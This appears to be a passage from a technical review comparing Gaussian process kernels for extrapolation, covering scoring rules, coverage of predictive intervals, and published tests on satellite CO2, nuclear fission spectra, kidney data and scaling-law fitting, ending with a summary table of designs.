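At 100 units the Matérn forecast covers 34% of outcomes, yet its CRPS is only 23% worse than the best possible. Its log score is 8.0 worse than the best possible, which means it gives the actual outcomes a density about three thousand times lower, in the geometric mean. If instead the truth has variance 1 and the forecast has variance 20, the log score is only 1.0 worse, while the CRPS is 0.57 worse in both cases. Because the CRPS penalises these two mistakes equally, a badly overconfident model can still have a respectable average CRPS.

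*An accuracy-runtime trade-off comparison of scalable Gaussian process approximations for spatial data* (2025) reports RMSE and log scores separately for interpolation and extrapolation sets. It compares fast approximations to GP regression, not kernels, but one result shows how sensitive the log score is to overconfidence. In a simulated interpolation test, one approximation scored 49 at a setting where the other six scored between 1.2 and 1.5. A log score that high arises when the errors are many times larger than the predicted standard deviation.

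### One tail is close to one observation

Errors along a single curve are correlated. For a random walk, the errors at distances s and t past the data, with s < t, have correlation √(s/t). At 80 and 100 units the correlation is 0.89, so twenty test points between those distances provide little more information than one.

A test therefore needs many independent functions. With 20, a correct 95% interval misses once on average at any given distance, and a nominal 95% interval that actually covers 80% misses four times. But in about one test out of five, the second interval misses at most twice, which would look acceptable. With 100 functions, the expected numbers of misses are 5 and 20, which are hard to confuse.

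### Heavier tails on satellite data

Ma and Bhadra (2019) compared their confluent hypergeometric kernel, whose correlation falls as a power of distance, with the Matérn kernel. They used 3,682 satellite measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide over the United States and its surroundings from the first half of June 2019. They held out an entire band of longitude to test extrapolation and a random 15% of the remaining points to test interpolation. Both models had a constant mean, and the authors fixed ν at 0.5 or 1.5.

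The table gives their results in parts per million. The last column is the RMSE in the band divided by the standard deviation implied by the average interval width, so a value near one means the errors are about as large as the model predicts.

| Kernel | RMSE, random points | RMSE, held-out band | Coverage of 95% intervals in the band | Average interval width in the band | RMSE ÷ implied standard deviation |
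|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn, ν = 0.5 | 0.672 | 1.478 | 92.9% | 5.10 | 1.14 |
| Matérn, ν = 1.5 | 0.675 | 1.599 | 95.1% | 5.04 | 1.24 |
| Confluent hypergeometric, ν = 0.5 | 0.676 | 1.263 | 92.1% | 4.72 | 1.05 |
| Confluent hypergeometric, ν = 1.5 | 0.735 | 1.227 | 93.7% | 4.86 | 0.99 |

In the band, the heavier tail lowered the error by 15% for ν = 0.5 and by 23% for ν = 1.5, with slightly narrower intervals and about the same coverage. At the random points it gave no improvement, and for ν = 1.5 it lowered coverage from 95% to 88%. The Matérn kernel would therefore have looked better on the random split alone.

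The fitted tail parameter α was about 0.38, so the correlation falls roughly as r^(−0.76). The fitted signal variance was also larger than the Matérn kernel's. A heavier tail narrows the intervals at a fixed σ_f, as explained in the section on the plateau, and this effect outweighed the rise in σ_f. In the gaps between satellite tracks, the standard errors were 10% to 20% smaller than with the Matérn kernel.

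This study tested the width of the intervals, but neither kernel has a variance that grows away from the data. The test also has only one held-out band, so it is more like filling a gap between observations than forecasting beyond them. Differences in coverage of one to three percentage points could come from a single patch of correlated errors. Ma and Bhadra's simulations, with 30 random fields for each setting, only tested predictions inside the sampled region. The two kernels did equally well when the true covariance was Matérn, but the Matérn kernel did much worse when the true covariance had a power-law tail.

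A later comparison found no such advantage. *Asymmetric Space-Time Covariance Functions via Hierarchical Mixtures* (2025) fits Gaussian, Matérn and confluent hypergeometric models to 157,968 air temperature readings and scores their forecasts by RMSE, log score, coverage and interval length. The researchers expected the confluent hypergeometric kernel's heavier tail to help at long range, but its results were essentially the same as the Matérn kernel's. The Gaussian kernel was clearly worse on RMSE, log score and coverage, and its intervals were much shorter. This is consistent with the Gaussian kernel's separate problem of giving too little variance between and just beyond the readings.

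### Fission spectra at unseen nuclei and energies

Prassa, Papadopoulou and Bompotas (2026), in *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Total Kinetic Energy Distributions in Neutron-Induced Fission*, trained GPs to imitate GEF, a computer model of nuclear fission. For a given target nucleus and neutron energy, GEF produces a spectrum, which gives the number of simulated fissions at each value of the fragments' total kinetic energy. The GPs predict that number from the nucleus's charge and mass, the neutron energy and the fragments' total kinetic energy.

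The training data were 44 spectra from 11 nuclei, at neutron energies up to 20 MeV. Both GPs used the sum of a Matérn-5/2 kernel and a Gaussian kernel, so their variance levels off far from the data. One also had a white-noise term. The table compares them on 11 unseen spectra in the same energy range and on five spectra of uranium-235, which was not in the training data.

| Model | RMSE, 11 test spectra (counts) | Average width of 95% intervals (counts) | Coverage, 11 test spectra | Coverage, uranium-235 |
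|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP | 177 | 656 | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| GP with white noise | 216 | 870 | 93.7% | 94.9% |

The plain GP predicted the test spectra more accurately and also matched the mean and width of the uranium-235 spectra more closely. Someone comparing the models on accuracy alone would therefore have chosen it, even though its 95% intervals covered only 54% of the values.

The overconfidence for uranium-235 probably comes from sampling noise rather than the plateau. Uranium-235 lies between uranium-234 and uranium-236, which are both in the training data. GEF's spectra contain random sampling noise, which the plain GP fits almost exactly as part of the function, and adding a noise term restored the coverage. Noise and a low plateau both produce overconfident intervals, so coverage alone cannot distinguish them.

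To test extrapolation in energy, Prassa and colleagues compared the GPs with a measured spectrum of plutonium-240 at 36 MeV, well above the 20 MeV limit. They found that the predictions became more sensitive to the choice of model, particularly for the GPs. They do not report the GPs' coverage at that energy, so the test does not show whether the intervals were wide enough.

The plain GP's length scales in neutron energy are roughly 19 MeV for the Matérn part and 5.5 MeV for the Gaussian part (1.9 and 0.55 times the interquartile range of the training energies). At 36 MeV, the Matérn part therefore has a correlation of about 0.6 with a spectrum at 20 MeV, and the Gaussian part has 0.01. At 73 MeV, the highest energy measured for plutonium-240, both correlations are below 0.05, so the forecast is essentially the prior.

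Exact GP regression needed too much computation for the larger data set that followed, so its results cover only neural networks, but they are still relevant to avoiding extrapolation. The intervals of a Bayesian neural network trained on spectra up to 20 MeV covered 52.3% of GEF's values above 40 MeV, compared with 92.3% when the training data covered the full energy range. To check that the energy range mattered rather than the number of spectra, Prassa and colleagues kept the number fixed and replaced some low-energy spectra with spectra between 20 and 40 MeV. The average error in the width of the distribution above 40 MeV fell from 5.6 to 1.8 MeV. When a simulation can supply data further out, extending the training range can help more than changing the kernel.

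### Three remedies for a mismatched kernel

In *Implications of Gaussian Process Kernel Mismatch for Out-of-Distribution Data*, Coker and Doshi-Velez (2023) found that fitted hyperparameters typically give the best predictions for test data like the training data, but can generalise poorly to inputs that differ systematically from it. Zhang's 2004 theorem gives one reason. Models with the same ratio σ_f²/ℓ^(2ν) are nearly interchangeable among dense readings, even though their uncertainty plateaus at different levels far from the data.

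Coker and Doshi-Velez tried three remedies. The first learns the function's smoothness from the data with a discrete cosine transform, which breaks a signal into cosine waves. The second is a Student-t process, and the third is a deep kernel. They report "some evidence" in favour of the first two, but not the deep kernel.

As shown earlier, neither a Student-t process nor a deep kernel makes uncertainty grow without limit. Learning the smoothness does not either, because a kernel made of cosine waves with fixed weights is normally stationary. Any improvement would therefore have to come from the uncertainty levelling off at a better height or a better distance from the data. The finding also concerns generalisation, which does not separate the width of the intervals from the accuracy of the mean.

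### Non-stationary kernels inside the training range

Noack and colleagues (2024) compared four models:

- a Matérn-3/2 kernel;
- the same kernel multiplied by fitted, input-dependent scales;
- a deep kernel;
- a deep GP, in which the output of one GP becomes the input of the next.

The tests used 50 noisy readings of a made-up function of one variable, daily maximum temperatures at US weather stations, and measurements from an X-ray scattering experiment. The predictions were scored by RMSE and CRPS.

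The stationary kernel had a surprisingly competitive RMSE and the best accuracy for its computing time. It had two or three hyperparameters, while the scaled kernel had 15 to 58 and the deep kernel 48 to 186. The non-stationary kernels estimated uncertainty better. On a synthetic function that is almost straight in the middle and oscillates quickly at both ends, the stationary kernel's error bars widened between readings in the middle as much as elsewhere, while those of the scaled and deep kernels were narrower there. The deep GP was not competitive on any data set, even after days of effort.

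On the X-ray data, the deep kernel had the best RMSE and CRPS but by far the lowest marginal likelihood, so a user who chose between these models by marginal likelihood would have rejected the one with the best predictions. Noack and colleagues suspect that the optimiser failed to find the best hyperparameters.

The test points were selected at random, so these results concern the width of the error bars only where there are data. The evidence on uncertainty is the CRPS, which also improves when the predicted mean becomes more accurate, and there are no coverage figures. Noack and colleagues warn that "extrapolation and non-stationary kernels are difficult to combine". They consider ordinary neural networks poorly equipped for extrapolation, but think a scaled kernel can be set up for it.

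Their own scaled kernel is not set up that way, since its error bars shrink beyond the data. Their deep kernel uses a ReLU network, whose output is a straight line beyond its last kink. If that line has a nonzero slope s, the kernel behaves there like a Matérn kernel with length scale ℓ/|s|, and the variance rises to the usual plateau. If the slope is zero, the error bar stays as wide as it is at that kink. The uncertainty everywhere outside the data therefore depends on the training data near the edge.

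### Letting a trend carry the extrapolation

*Inference at the data's edge* (2024) suggests combining a Gaussian kernel with periodic and polynomial kernels so that predictions don't drift back to the mean outside the data. Two machine-learning studies tested models that extrapolate mainly through a trend.

*Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (Jha, Onuţu and colleagues, 2026) deals with scaling laws, which predict the loss of a large model from smaller training runs. The basic formula is L = E + A·C^α, where L is the loss and C is the computation used in training. Fitting the constants E, A and α normally takes a full grid of runs over model sizes, amounts of data and training settings. Jha and colleagues instead use Bayesian optimisation to choose a few runs and a GP to estimate the losses of the others. They then fit the formula to the lowest loss at each level of C.

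They replayed an existing collection of 909 runs, hid those with more than half the maximum computation, and repeated the search with ten random seeds. The GP's inputs were the logarithms of the model size, the amount of data and the training settings. They compared four kernels:

| Kernel | Variance far from the data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matérn-5/2 on all inputs | levels off | the default, good overall |
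| Linear on all inputs | grows as the square of distance | often the smallest errors in E, A and α, but typically worse overall |
| Sum of the two | grows as the square of distance | typically better than the linear kernel alone |
| Linear on model size and data, plus Matérn on the training settings | grows with model size and data | weak on most measures |

The study measures the errors in the fitted constants, the squared error on the hidden runs, and the share of the best runs that the search found. It does not score interval widths, although three of these kernels have a growing variance. The widths matter only indirectly, because the search rule uses them to choose the next run.

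The GP also extrapolates very little. Early in the search it has to estimate results for runs larger than any completed one, but the formula makes all the long-range predictions. At 10²⁹ operations, more than a million times the computation of the largest run, the loss predicted with the default kernel and 1% of the grid's total computation differed by 1.6% on average from the prediction of a fit to the full grid. Both fits use the same formula, so comparing them does not test whether the formula still holds at that scale. Jha and colleagues note that their method does not carry the GP's uncertainty through to the constants of the law.

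*A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets* (2023) uses a GP with a power-law mean function to predict a classifier's accuracy with 2 to 50 times as much training data. A mean function based on the arctangent worked as well up to twice the data, but levelled off too early beyond that. Across 100 random splits, the power-law model's 95% intervals consistently contained 100% of the outcomes, so they were wider than necessary. Intervals around a well-chosen trend can therefore be conservative, although different splits of the same data sets are not independent trials.

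### Direct tests of a growing variance

Few published tests directly compare Brownian, spline or intrinsic kernels with Matérn kernels on data held out at the ends of the range. The closest is the kidney study by Bolin and colleagues, in which the intrinsic model with linearly growing variance did best. The study's 300 patients provide many separate curves, and its scores account for the width of the predictive distributions.

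The comparison was also fair to the stationary models, because individual intercepts let their forecasts return to each patient's own level instead of the average of all patients. The intrinsic model still did best on a third measure, a rescaled CRPS that limits the influence of patients with large errors. It scored 0.444, against 0.461 to 0.471 for the next three models and 0.505 for the worst.

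The study did not include plain Brownian motion. UK clinical guidelines call for referring patients to a specialist if their kidney function falls by more than 5% a year, so doctors need an estimate of the slope, and Brownian motion has no defined slope. The scores average over all nine forecasts per patient, so they do not show how far ahead the advantage of linear growth would last.

The best evidence on how the plain random walk performs at different distances from the training data is Lunsford and West's test on economic series, described in the previous section, but that test did not include Matérn kernels.

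### The designs side by side

In the table, d is the distance past the last reading. The last column lists the most relevant test for each design, but several of these tests did not measure the width of the error bars far from the data.

| Design | Variance far from the data | Mean far from the data | What the user must assume | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matérn and other stationary kernels | levels off at σ_f² | returns to the prior mean | the function stays within a known distance of that mean | Ma and Bhadra: 92–95% coverage in one missing band; Bolin and colleagues: often biased forecasts |
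| Student-t process | levels off at a height that depends on the readings | returns to the prior mean | only the overall scale is unknown | Coker and Doshi-Velez: some evidence in favour |
| Brownian motion | grows as d | stays at the last value | changes over separate stretches are independent | Lunsford and West: 72% coverage of 68% intervals at 25 years for drifting series, far too wide for others |
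| Integrated Brownian motion, cubic splines | grows as d³ | continues the last slope | the slope drifts without limit | Bolin and colleagues: worst of five models |
| Intrinsic Whittle–Matérn field, α = β = 1 | grows as d | continues the last slope, then flattens | the slope returns to zero over a known distance | Bolin and colleagues: best of five models |
| Linear trend with unknown coefficients | grows as d² | follows a straight line | the slope never changes permanently | Jha and colleagues: mixed results, widths not scored |
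| Power law in the mean function, stationary kernel | levels off around the curve | follows the curve | the formula holds beyond the data | *A Probabilistic Method to Predict Classifier Accuracy on Larger Datasets*: 100% coverage of 95% intervals |
| Input-dependent scale g | approaches g(x)²σ_f² | returns to the prior mean | the formula for g holds beyond the data | Göttling and colleagues: acceptable coverage overall with a scale from theory; Elmer and colleagues: missed the truth outside the data |
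| Deep kernel | never exceeds σ_f² | usually returns to the prior mean | the network behaves sensibly beyond the data | Noack and colleagues: good scores, but only inside the training range |
| Prior learned from earlier curves | follows the spread of those curves, then the base kernel | follows their average, adjusted to the new readings | the new function resembles the earlier ones | Lin and colleagues: best average CRPS rank on learning curves until the last stretch |
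| Average over growth rates | a mixture of the models' variances | a mixture of their forecasts | a prior over growth rates | Lunsford and West: right coverage at 25 years for mean-reverting series, 39% instead of 68% for drifting ones |
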